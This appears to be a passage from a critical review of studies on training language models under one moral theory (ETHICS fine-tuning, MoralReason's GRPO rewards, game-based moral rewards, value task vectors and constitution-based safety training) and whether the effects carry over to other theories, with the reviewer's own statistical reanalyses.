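Takeshita and colleagues went in the opposite direction, from theories to everyday judgments. They wanted a system that could make moral decisions without knowing which theory is right. Their method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, scores each option under several theories, converts the scores to a common scale, and adds them up, weighted by one's confidence in each theory. To get a separate model for each theory, they fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a 2021 language model, on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue tasks in ETHICS. The three models scored 81.6%, 78.0% and 76.3% on their own tasks.

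The team then tested each model on the short items of the commonsense task, which are labeled by whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. None of the models predicts that label directly, so the team had to convert their outputs.

| Trained on | How the output became a verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | | 50.0% |
| Utilitarianism | Is the situation's pleasantness above a cut-off? | 76.5% |
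| Deontology | Is the act reasonable for someone whose role is "a human"? | 71.5% |
| Virtue ethics | Is the best-fitting trait word positive or negative? | 77.1% |
| All three, combined | Sum of the three rescaled scores | 82.3% |

All three models beat chance by more than 20 points. RoBERTa-large scored 90.4% after training on the commonsense task itself, so training on a single theory closed half to two thirds of the gap between chance and that score. The comparison is rough, because RoBERTa-large's test also included long stories from Reddit.

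Takeshita and colleagues conclude that each theory's verdicts correlate with those of commonsense morality. If so, the overlap in labels could account for the whole result. Suppose that the utilitarian model gives the correct utilitarian verdict on 80% of the commonsense items, and that this verdict matches the commonsense label on a share *q* of them. If the model's errors are equally common on matching and non-matching items, its accuracy is

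0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*),

which comes to 76.5% when *q* is about 94%. The same assumption gives a *q* of about 86% for the deontology model. Both figures are plausible for a dataset without moral dilemmas, given how often the theories agree on clear cases. But the 80% is only an assumption, and the study did not label the commonsense items under the three theories, so the true overlap is unknown.

A small check by three philosophy PhD students gave a similar result. They read pairs of items from the commonsense test and judged whether each model's output was appropriate to its theory. They approved all 12 utilitarian outputs they could assess, 13 of 15 deontological outputs and all 17 virtue outputs. On these items, a model could usually satisfy both its own theory and common sense.

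Sentiment is the other likely explanation. The utilitarian labels in ETHICS record pleasantness, and in this dataset pleasant acts are usually morally acceptable too, though an act like reading a flatmate's love letters can be pleasant for the narrator and still wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the commonsense task as a difficult kind of sentiment prediction, in which a model must predict whether people would react well or badly to what they read. Texts about theft and cruelty tend to contain unpleasant words, so a model that can rate pleasantness has already learned part of the commonsense task.

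The virtue model's judgments explicitly depend on sentiment. The team tried 695 trait words on each act, took the one the model rated as the best fit, and looked it up in a sentiment dictionary. The step from "dishonest" to "wrong" therefore came from the dictionary, not from the training on virtue ethics. The utilitarian model also relied on data from outside its own theory, because the team chose its cut-off using 1,000 labelled commonsense items. A useful control would be a copy of DeBERTa trained to rate film reviews, with its output converted in the same ways. If that copy also scored in the seventies, the moral labels would have added very little.

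The combined score of 82.3% fits the three models having learned one shared signal as well as it fits their having learned different things, because an average of three noisy readings of one signal is also more accurate than each reading alone. Each model's scores on the other two theories' items, such as the utilitarian model's score on deontology items, would have been more revealing. Takeshita and colleagues had all the models and test sets needed to produce these six scores but report none of them.

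### Moral labels without human labellers

Much of what this training seems to teach may already be in the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had base models label ETHICS items without any human answers to learn from. Base models are trained to continue text but have not been trained further as chatbots.

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the most coherent set of labels. A set scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others, and it loses points for contradictions, such as calling A more pleasant than B and B more pleasant than A. The search starts with random labels on a few items, then repeatedly proposes a label for a new item or a different label for an old one. It keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck.

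Alizadeh and colleagues applied this to 1,024 items from each of four ETHICS tasks, leaving out virtue ethics. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65% with a plain prompt to 86% on commonsense morality, from about 58% to 80% on deontology and justice, and from 52% to only 60% on utilitarianism. Mistral 7B reached 96% on commonsense morality but also just 60% on utilitarianism. Models fine-tuned on their own labels did about as well on most tasks as models fine-tuned on human labels. These are accuracies on single items, so they are not comparable with the all-or-nothing scores above. If errors were independent, 80% accuracy on single deontology items would mean getting only 41% of groups entirely right.

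These results suggest that fine-tuning on a theory's labels partly brings out judgments the model could already make. If so, such training may change the kind of judgment a model gives by default more than the information it has about each theory, and that default could affect its answers to questions on any topic. The study does not test either possibility. Coherence also doesn't guarantee morality, because labels can be predictable for the wrong reason, for instance if they track how pleasant each text is.

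The low utilitarian scores probably have more to do with fine distinctions in pleasantness than with utilitarian reasoning. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of weighing consequences across many people, but the ETHICS task doesn't require this. One of their own examples compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, one in which he giggles whenever the narrator finds him and one in which the game tires him out enough to nap without whining. The choice is hard because both afternoons are pleasant.

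The study also aimed to test whether models fine-tuned on their own labels generalise across moral theories. It reports results for each theory, but none comes from training on one theory and testing on another. Alizadeh and colleagues did remove one practical obstacle to such a test by rewriting all four tasks as true-or-false claims, so a model trained on one task could answer the others without the conversions that Takeshita and colleagues needed.

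### Training on choices that are not about morality

A transfer study needs training on non-moral data as a control. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) provides a possible example. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict each participant's next choice, using 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Typical tasks were choosing between gambles, learning which of two slot machines pays better and remembering strings of digits.

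Oh and Gobet report that this kind of training measurably weakens abilities far removed from the training data. If training on gambles and memory tests also changed a model's ETHICS scores, the change would be unlikely to be cross-theory transfer, because that training did not teach a moral theory. If it changed the scores on two tasks by different amounts, a similar difference after training on deontology would not by itself show that deontology is closer to one theory than to another.

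Their main results show that the effects of fine-tuning can be uneven even within psychology. The largest model's prediction error fell from 0.647 to 0.509 for new participants in experiments it was trained on, and from 0.869 to 0.788 in experiments it was not trained on, so part of the benefit carried over. A model with 1.7 billion parameters also improved overall on the new experiments, with its error falling from 0.98 to 0.89. But its error more than doubled, from 0.28 to 0.63, on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. An average over the ETHICS tasks could similarly hide worse performance on one theory.

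### Changing one judgment at a time

All of these studies trained models on many examples at once. Ripa and Davies (*CounterMoral*, 2026) instead changed single judgments and measured how far each change spread. Their dataset has 300 specific actions for each of four theories: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and care ethics, which stresses caring relationships and responding to people's needs. Each edit replaces a usual judgment with an unusual one. For example, one edit makes the model complete a sentence about cheating in an exam with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

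Ripa and Davies tried five methods, mainly on GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019:

- **Ordinary fine-tuning** adjusts the weights of one layer.
- **LoRA** trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone.
- **ROME** rewrites part of one layer so that a particular phrase calls up a new word.
- **SERAC** stores the edits separately and uses a classifier to decide when one applies.
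- **IKE** puts examples of the edit in the prompt.

The table averages the results over the four theories. The first three columns show how often the new judgment became the model's top prediction. The last column shows how much the edit changed the model's probabilities for similar actions whose judgments should have stayed the same.

| Method | Edited sentence | Action reworded | Verb reworded | Change on similar actions (percentage points) |
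|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63% | 16% | 18% | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 100% | 86% | 93% | 0.09 |
| ROME | 100% | 27% | 79% | 0.04 |
| SERAC | 100% | 75% | 73% | 0.00 |
| IKE | 100% | 81% | 57% | 0.27 |

Edits made with LoRA carried over to most rewordings but hardly affected similar actions, so a model can apparently learn a new moral judgment without applying it widely. With every method except SERAC, edits spread most for utilitarianism, but even there the average spread never exceeded 0.74 points.

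These tiny numbers are less reassuring than they look, because a small model often assigns a low probability to any one word, such as "irresponsibility", to begin with, which leaves little room for change. Ripa and Davies first counted how often the model's answers on similar actions stayed the same, but that measure was identical for every method, so they switched to probabilities. They acknowledge that their test of spread is limited.

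The edits also differ from training on a theory. No deontological principle implies that cheating shows creativity, and one of the utilitarian edits only replaces one benefit of funding wildlife conservation, protecting biodiversity, with another, protecting tourism. A single odd judgment is unlikely to change a model's other judgments, but thousands that follow one principle might. Ripa and Davies also measured the edits' spread only within each theory. To test transfer, a researcher could edit a model's deontological verdict on the householder's lie and then ask the model for a utilitarian verdict on the same lie.

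## Does rewarding one theory's choices make the others less likely?

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, making the high-scoring ones more probable. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained three copies of a small language model this way, one each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then scored every copy under all three theories. The utilitarian copy's scores for the other two theories fell almost to zero. Much of this apparent negative transfer follows from how An and Du chose the questions and calculated the scores.

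### Training by comparing answers

An and Du used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced to train models in mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same prompt.

One dilemma in *MoralReason* concerns a wounded enemy soldier who cannot fight now but soon will. The dataset labels killing him as the utilitarian choice and refusing as the choice of the other two theories. During utilitarian training, the model writes four answers to such a dilemma, each with reasoning and a choice. A program adds up two rewards for each answer. The first is 3 points if the choice is the utilitarian one, −1 if it is not, and −3 if the program cannot identify the choice. The second is 0.3 points for each word in the reasoning that appears on a list for utilitarianism,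 up to 2 points.

GRPO converts each reward *r_i* into an advantage,

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Four invented answers to the soldier dilemma would get these values:

| Choice | Listed words used | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 2 | 3.6 | +1.14 |
| Kill | 0 | 3.0 | +0.84 |
| Refuse | 2 | −0.4 | −0.84 |
| Refuse | 0 | −1.0 | −1.14 |

The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. The standard version also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point.

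An and Du capped the keyword reward so that vocabulary could not outweigh the choice. A wrong choice with the maximum keyword reward earns 1 point, while a right choice with no keywords earns 3. But the cap works only if the four answers contain different choices. If all four are to kill, and two of them use two listed words each, the rewards are 3.6, 3.6, 3.0 and 3.0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Using two extra words then influences the model about as much as changing the choice did in the table. If the model already makes the rewarded choice every time on a dilemma, GRPO can only change the vocabulary it uses there.

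### The published scores

The dilemmas are the 680 ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice. An and Du asked Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to reason under each theory and pick an option. Its choices differed between theories on 171 scenarios, called conflict items. An and Du used the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing.

An and Du first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on examples from all three theories so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then trained it in a separate run for each theory, with up to 150 steps per run. In the test prompts, they named no theory and asked only for the most appropriate action.

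| Training | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarian rewards | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontological rewards | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Virtue rewards | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

After deontological training, the virtue score dropped but the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.265. An and Du nevertheless write that both scores "drop", and the project page for *MoralReason* describes this training as suppressing the competing theories.

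The virtue score declined during virtue training, so the best version of the model was the one before any reward training, and the last row repeats the first. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned so far towards virtue ethics that rewards could add little. The way GRPO works may explain why. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a group of answers gives no signal when all of them agree. If the model makes the rewarded choice with probability *p*, all the answers in a group of four agree with probability *p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁴, which is 16% when *p* is 0.6 and 66% when *p* is 0.9. In *MoralReason*, the keyword reward could still differ between answers in those groups, so the model might have practised the vocabulary of virtue without changing its choices. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not the decline.

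### Scores that must sum to one

Let *s_f* be the model's raw agreement with theory *f*. Since each theory endorses one of the two options in nearly every scenario, this is in effect the share of test items on which the model makes that theory's choice. An and Du do not report these shares. They report

*score_f* = exp(*s_f*/τ) / [exp(*s_U*/τ) + exp(*s_D*/τ) + exp(*s_V*/τ)],

where *U*, *D* and *V* are the three theories and τ is a positive number called the temperature. This function, the softmax, makes the three scores sum to one. When one score rises, at least one other has to fall, whatever the model has learned. Suppose that a model agrees with every theory on 50% of items, so that each score is 0.33, and that training raises only its agreement with utilitarianism, to 60%. With τ = 0.1, the deontological score falls to 0.21 even though the model makes the deontological choice exactly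 as often as before.

An and Du never state the temperature they used, but their results limit what it can be. Dividing one score by another cancels the denominator, so for the copy trained on utilitarian rewards

*s_U* − *s_D* = τ · ln(0.964 / 0.014) ≈ 4.23τ.

Raw agreement lies between 0 and 1, so this gap cannot exceed 1 and τ must be below about 0.24. A temperature of 1 is impossible because even a model that always agreed with one theory and never with the others would then score only 0.58, slightly less than the untrained model's virtue score.

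A low temperature makes small differences look large. At τ = 0.1, the following shares would reproduce the published scores to within rounding. They are one possibility among many, not An and Du's data.

| Training | Utilitarian choices | Deontological choices | Virtue choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Utilitarian rewards | 71% | 29% | 33% |
| Deontological rewards | 45% | 54% | 33% |

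On these figures, a model with a deontological score of 0.014 still makes the deontological choice on 29% of items. At τ = 0.02, a gap of only 8 points between the utilitarian copy's utilitarian and deontological choices would produce the same scores. The published numbers therefore show the order of the three theories for each copy but not the size of any shift.

The same problem affects the surprising rise in the utilitarian score. In the table, deontological training lowers the share of utilitarian choices from 50% to 45%, but the utilitarian score rises because the share of virtue choices falls much further. Other shares that fit the published scores equally well would make utilitarian choices more common. With only 50 test items, a share near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so a change of this size would be weak evidence of an effect in either direction.

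### A trade-off built into the questions

Reporting raw agreement would not remove the trade-off entirely. When three theories disagree about two options, one theory always differs from the other two. An and Du report how often each theory favours the first option and how strongly the theories' choices correlate. These figures imply that utilitarianism differs from the other two on about 99 of the 171 conflict items, deontology on 55 and virtue ethics on 17. Utilitarianism and deontology therefore require different choices on 154 items, or 90%, where a model can agree more with one only by agreeing less with the other. Deontological training could also have improved the utilitarian answers on the remaining 509 scenarios, where all three theories agree, but An and Du left these out of both the training and the test.

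These counts also make the deontological result look odd. Deontology agrees with virtue ethics on 99 of the conflict items and with utilitarianism on only 17. A copy that had learned the deontological choices should therefore have kept much of its agreement with virtue ethics, but the copy trained on deontology scored lower on virtue ethics than on utilitarianism. Unless the 50 test items are very different from the rest, this is possible only if the copy still made the utilitarian choice on at least two fifths of the items where no other theory favours that choice. It had moved towards the deontological choices but had not learned to make them consistently.

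A simpler possible explanation for the utilitarian result is that the model learned to answer B. According to the same published figures, the utilitarian choice is the second option on 79–87% of the conflict items, and the deontological choice is the first option on 77–85%. In An and Du's example prompt, the first option is A and the second is B, and they do not mention shuffling the order. If the order was fixed, a model could get most of the utilitarian reward by always answering B. With τ = 0.15 and the middle of these ranges, this model would score about 0.96 for utilitarianism, 0.01 for deontology and 0.03 for virtue ethics, very close to the utilitarian copy's scores.

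The copy may have learned to answer B, to favour drastic acts, or to weigh consequences. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the second option is often the more drastic act, such as killing the soldier or helping a dying mother to end her life. Swapping the options would reveal a preference for B, and dilemmas in which the milder act has the better consequences would then distinguish the other two explanations. A preference for A cannot explain the deontological copy's scores, because always answering A would have left its virtue score well above its utilitarian one.

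Claude's labels are another weak point. MoralChoice's human annotators established that the scenarios were ambiguous, but Claude decided what each theory required in both the training and test items. A copy that learned Claude's quirks would therefore score well even where a philosopher would reject the label. An and Du also reported each copy's best test score from any point in training. The utilitarian copy did best at the last step, but the deontological one peaked at step 75 and then declined. Picking the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the effect, and with one run per theory, readers can't tell how much another run would differ.

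Because the test prompts named no theory, even a large and genuine shift might only be a change in how the model answers by default. Such a change is consistent with all three hypotheses about moral valence, so *MoralReason* provides little evidence for one over the others.

### Games in which one habit earns both rewards

In an earlier study, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The model's opponent played tit for tat, copying the model's previous move.

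Tennant and colleagues compared several rewards, two of them moral. The deontological reward took away 3 points whenever the model defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. The utilitarian reward was the two players' combined points. Another reward, the model's own points, was a selfish comparison. The moral rewards are narrow versions of their theories, since the deontological one teaches a single rule and the utilitarian one counts only points in a game. But because the rewards come from the rules of the game, nobody had to judge what each theory requires.

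Both moral rewards had the intended effect. The deontological copy soon almost never defected against cooperators, and it also came to favour cooperation in general, which its reward did not require. The utilitarian copy learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent, while the selfish copy learned to defect. Copies trained first on selfish and then on moral rewards partly unlearned their defection.

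The team then tested each copy in five games against an opponent that moved at random. They measured moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward available and the reward the copy got. The utilitarian copy did as well on deontological regret as the deontological copy. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The utilitarian copy had the lowest utilitarian regret in most of the games, while the deontological copy usually defected after its opponent had defected. The deontological rule allows this, but it often reduces the combined points.

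Tennant and colleagues attribute the first result to the utilitarian copy almost always cooperating, since a player who always cooperates can never break the deontological rule. The payoffs show that the two rewards rarely conflicted. The average combined points per round against an opponent who cooperates half the time are as follows.

| Game | If the model cooperates | If the model defects |
|---|---|---|
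| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 |

In the first four games, always cooperating satisfies both moral rewards. The rewards conflict only in defective coordination, where defecting earns more combined points even after the opponent has cooperated, when the rule forbids it. The utilitarian copy cooperated there too, so it did badly by the utilitarian standard. It had evidently learned a habit of cooperating rather than a general aim of maximising everyone's points. Items on which the theories agree have the same effect in a transfer matrix. *MoralReason* used only items on which the theories conflict and found a trade-off, while most of these games reward the same behaviour under both theories and show a benefit.

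The habit may also have depended on how the game was presented. The training prompts called the moves "action1" and "action2", and Tennant and colleagues used new names for the main tests. When they instead swapped the meanings of the original names, the selfish copy appeared very moral and the moral copies appeared worse, because each kept choosing the name it had learned to choose. Reversing the rows and columns of the payoff table also made the selfish copy look more cooperative than the moral ones. When prompts described a similar situation without giving payoffs, the copies' choices were closer to random, although the two moral copies still leaned towards cooperation.

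Later work suggests that moral rewards in games can affect behaviour elsewhere, depending on the game. *Pedagogical Games* (ICML 2026) found that training on purely numerical, repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pool, reduced harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35%. Training on two-player games of reciprocity, such as the prisoner's dilemma, had no such effect.

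Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, also started from games but used supervised fine-tuning. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on the choices of a purely self-interested player, and another on the choices of a player who also gives weight to the Kantian question of whether an act would be right if everyone did it. Both copies then said that a self-driving car should save the greater number of people. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be the passengers at risk, but the Kantian copy's answer did not depend on who was in the car.

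Training on a partly Kantian objective did not stop the model from giving the utilitarian verdict, but this is weak evidence that Kantian training doesn't change utilitarian answers. In economic models of this kind, the Kantian player asks how well things would turn out if everyone acted the same way, and so considers consequences that Kant himself ignored in the case of the householder's lie. Neither copy learned a utilitarian objective, so we also can't compare this result with the effect of utilitarian training on Kantian answers.

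### Separating a value from its dataset

In both *MoralReason* and the games, a model might have learned a regularity in the prompts instead of a moral principle. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, tried to separate the two by working directly with the changes that training makes to a model's weights. They studied the values of honesty, justice and autonomy (respecting other people's choices), not moral theories. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both care about honesty, for different reasons, so a shift from justice to honesty is not a shift from one theory to another.

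GPT-4o wrote 4,000 two-option dilemmas for each pair of values. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a struggling younger sibling has been lying about homework. Gemini 3 Flash checked all 12,000 dilemmas and proposed edits to about a third. Agarwal and Choudhury then trained small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, to prefer one value in a pair without naming the preference in the prompt. Before training, the models usually picked whichever option came first. Afterwards, they made the desired choice on more than 98% of new AI-generated dilemmas and over 90% of human-written ones. The options appeared in random order, so a preference for one letter could not have produced these results.

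Agarwal and Choudhury next tried to reverse a preference without further training. They subtracted a model's original weights θ₀ from its trained weights to get a task vector Δ, which contains every change training made to the weights. They then subtracted Δ from the original weights. If Δ contained only a preference for honesty over justice, this should have made the model prefer justice, but the model produced garbage. They concluded that Δ also contained the ability to follow the answer format, which the subtraction had reversed too.

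To isolate that ability, they took two models trained on opposite preferences for another pair, such as justice over autonomy and autonomy over justice. Averaging their task vectors should roughly cancel the preferences and leave an instruction vector Δ_instr, which contains what the two models learned in common. The team then removed the part of Δ that lay along this vector:

Δ_pref = Δ − [(Δ · Δ_instr) / ‖Δ_instr‖²] Δ_instr.

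Finally, they built a new model with weights θ₀ + γ₁Δ_instr − γ₂Δ_pref, tuning the strengths γ₁ and γ₂ on a separate set of dilemmas. This model keeps the answer format but has the opposite preference. The 3-billion-parameter version reached at least 97% of the accuracy of a model trained directly on the reversed preference, except on honesty and justice in Hindi, where it reached about 85%. The smaller version reached at least 93% of the directly trained model's accuracy on one pair of values and at least 80% on the other two pairs.

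Agarwal and Choudhury take this as evidence that the vector represents an abstract value, independent of the wording of the dilemmas. But the subtraction removes only what different pairs of values have in common. Suppose the honest option usually contains the word "tell", and a model has only learned to pick options with that word. Reversing its task vector would make it avoid the word, which would look just like a preference for justice over honesty. The human-written dilemmas are a better test of whether the model has learned the value, but there are only 20 for each pair, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 7 points.

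Preferences also failed to combine. A model that ranks honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should rank honesty above autonomy, but adding the two preference vectors produced nearly random choices, even after an extensive search for the best vector strengths. If the first vector had made honesty count for more in general and the second had made autonomy count for less, their sum should have favoured honesty. Each vector therefore seems to have been specific to the pair of values it came from. Agarwal and Choudhury also found that the vectors were more than 80 degrees apart, but this is weaker evidence than the failed combination, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and different changes to the weights can have similar effects on a model's answers.

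## Does safety training written from one theory give a model that theory's views?

A deontologist, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist would normally all want a chatbot to refuse to help with a crime, but for different reasons. (Consequentialism is the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their outcomes.) In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons alone can change a model's wider moral views. They trained copies of a small model to refuse similar requests for different reasons, then asked each copy whether it endorsed general statements about ethics. An and Du, by contrast, rewarded choices on which the theories conflict.

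The copies trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with utilitarian statements and mostly less with deontological ones. The copies trained on deontological answers showed the opposite pattern, though less consistently. But the training answers sometimes state a theory's principles outright, so the copies may have learned how to talk about ethics more than how to make ethical decisions.

### From a harmful request to a training example

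Del Pinal and colleagues started from Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to follow ordinary instructions without teaching it to refuse anything. They then wrote four "constitutions", each with a preamble and ten articles. The consequentialist one makes rightness depend only on outcomes. The deontological one forbids certain acts whatever their benefits and bars anyone from using a person merely as a means. The virtue-based one, adapted from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, tells the assistant to pursue its own rational excellence. The fourth adapts Aristotle's account of natural slavery and tells the assistant to take its goals from humans. Because this "subordinate" constitution represents none of the three theories, it helps to show which effects any constitution would have.

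To turn a constitution into training data, the team used a method from Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. One of the requests asks for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The process has these steps:

1. The helpful-only model answers with a list of more than 35 tactics, such as spreading rumours and sabotaging the co-worker's projects.
2. A much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, criticises this answer in the light of the consequentialist constitution. The tactics would distress the co-worker, make the workplace less productive and fail to give everyone's welfare equal weight.
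3. Hermes rewrites the answer. The first attempt says that intentionally harming others is never the right path, which sounds more like a deontologist.
4. After three rounds of criticism and revision, the answer says that the plan would do more harm than good, because it would hurt the colleague and erode the team's trust.
5. The team pairs the original request with this final answer. The pair is the training example, and the criticism is left behind.

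Under the deontological constitution, the final answer to the same request cites the co-worker's inviolable dignity and states that an act is right because it conforms to moral norms, not because it has good results. The virtue-based answer is a refusal that cites honesty and integrity, while the subordinate one stresses professionalism and suggests going to a manager.

Each copy's dataset had 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness and 500 of safety. For each constitution, one copy got safety examples from many categories, one got only requests about harassment, and one got only requests about illegal acts, making twelve copies in total. The team removed any harassment request that touched on chemical or biological harm and checked that no request about illegal acts involved misinformation, so that they could test each single-category copy on a kind of harm missing from its safety examples.

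### A gain that all four constitutions shared

Del Pinal and colleagues gave each copy 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, five times each, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answers were harmful. Before safety training, 92.1% of answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage after training. Its last two columns cover the categories missing from the narrow copies' safety training, where 97.6% and 90.7% of the original model's answers were harmful.

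| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Chemical and biological harm, after harassment only | Misinformation, after illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Virtue-based | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

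Del Pinal and colleagues call this spread from narrow safety training to general safety "emergent alignment". Even the worst copy gave harmful answers to only 35.8% of the requests. Every constitution produced most of this improvement, so it is little evidence about any particular theory. The improvement may not require moral reasons, since HarmBench contains only harmful requests and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The examples of ordinary helpfulness make blanket refusal less likely. Training another copy on refusals without reasons would show how much the constitutions added.

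The differences between constitutions are smaller and mostly less certain. Del Pinal and colleagues emphasise that the ranking changes with the training data. For example, the virtue-based copy was safest after broad training, but the consequentialist copy was safest after training on harassment. They conclude that developers should choose between ethical theories partly by their "projectability", or how well the training carries over to new situations.

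However, the significance tests treated five answers to one request as five independent observations. If a copy's five answers always agreed, the 3.5-point gap between the consequentialist and virtue-based copies after harassment training would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. The subordinate constitution's poor overall result is more convincing, because that constitution came last after all three kinds of training.

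### Which theory's statements the copies endorsed

The second test used 360 statements from an existing collection, with 100 each on deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and 60 on deferring to authority. One utilitarian statement is "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". Each copy had to answer whether it would say each statement. About half the statements in each set oppose that set's view, so a copy that said yes to everything would score about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 classified each reply as agreeing with the view, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous.

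Each cell in the table shows the percentage of replies that agreed with the view, followed by the percentage that disagreed. The rest were ambiguous.

| Constitution | Safety examples | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63 / 26 | 61 / 32 | 93 / 7 | 57 / 40 |
| Consequentialist | Broad | 13 / 78 | 82 / 7 | 72 / 19 | 43 / 32 |
| | Harassment | 32 / 55 | 84 / 10 | 76 / 17 | 38 / 33 |
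| | Illegal acts | 56 / 28 | 75 / 21 | 86 / 13 | 45 / 45 |
| Deontological | Broad | 63 / 12 | 16 / 69 | 80 / 13 | 53 / 43 |
| | Harassment | 96 / 3 | 35 / 59 | 89 / 9 | 53 / 45 |
| | Illegal acts | 94 / 4 | 60 / 34 | 96 / 4 | 55 / 38 |
| Virtue-based | Broad | 69 / 22 | 59 / 22 | 90 / 7 | 45 / 43 |
| | Harassment | 65 / 31 | 47 / 38 | 95 / 3 | 47 / 45 |
| | Illegal acts | 60 / 35 | 69 / 23 | 91 / 8 | 53 / 43 |
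| Subordinate | Broad | 30 / 0 | 25 / 2 | 42 / 0 | 33 / 5 |
| | Harassment | 79 / 11 | 60 / 24 | 89 / 9 | 68 / 27 |
| | Illegal acts | 73 / 21 | 72 / 22 | 94 / 4 | 63 / 35 |

Del Pinal and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these percentages. With 100 statements, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, and with 60, about 13. A difference of less than about 14 points between two mid-range rates could easily be due to chance. These margins also leave out variation between training runs, which nobody can estimate from one run per copy.

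Several shifts are far too large for the choice of statements to explain. The broad consequentialist copy agreed with utilitarianism 21 percentage points more often than the original model and with deontology 50 points less often. The deontological copy trained on harassment agreed with deontology 33 points more often and with utilitarianism 26 points less often. Training on one theory's reasons can evidently reduce a model's agreement with another theory. Unlike the scores in *MoralReason*, these percentages don't have to sum to one, so a gain for one theory doesn't force a loss for another.

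Some of the losses may still come from the choice of statements. One of the opposing statements in the utilitarian set is that people should always follow moral rules, even when breaking them would do less harm. A copy that accepts this statement loses a point on utilitarianism for endorsing deontology.

Even so, the copies' gains on deontology did not match their losses on utilitarianism. The deontological copy trained on illegal acts gained 31 points on deontology and lost only one on utilitarianism. The broad deontological copy lost 45 points on utilitarianism and gained none on deontology. Its disagreement with deontology fell from 26% to 12%, but its ambiguous replies became more common. Among its clear replies, agreement rose from 71% to 84%.

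To compare the constitutions, Del Pinal and colleagues calculated a "voice" for each copy:

voice = (change on the constitution's own view) − (average change on the other three).

| Constitution | Broad | Harassment | Illegal acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | +49.1 | +45.1 | +22.6 |
| Deontological | +20.4 | +44.1 | +30.9 |
| Virtue-based | −0.4 | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| Subordinate | +16.7 | +8.0 | −0.7 |

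A copy can have a positive voice without having adopted its constitution's view. The broad deontological copy's +20.4 and the broad subordinate copy's +16.7 both come entirely from lower agreement with the other views. The subordinate copy gave ambiguous replies to 58–73% of the statements in each set. Its agreement with deference fell by 23 points, and its agreement with every other view fell further.

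The distinctive effects measured in the virtue-based copies are close enough to zero that they could be due to chance. The original model already agreed with 93% of the virtue statements, which left little room for agreement to rise. The test therefore found distinctive effects for two of the four constitutions and provides little evidence about virtue ethics.

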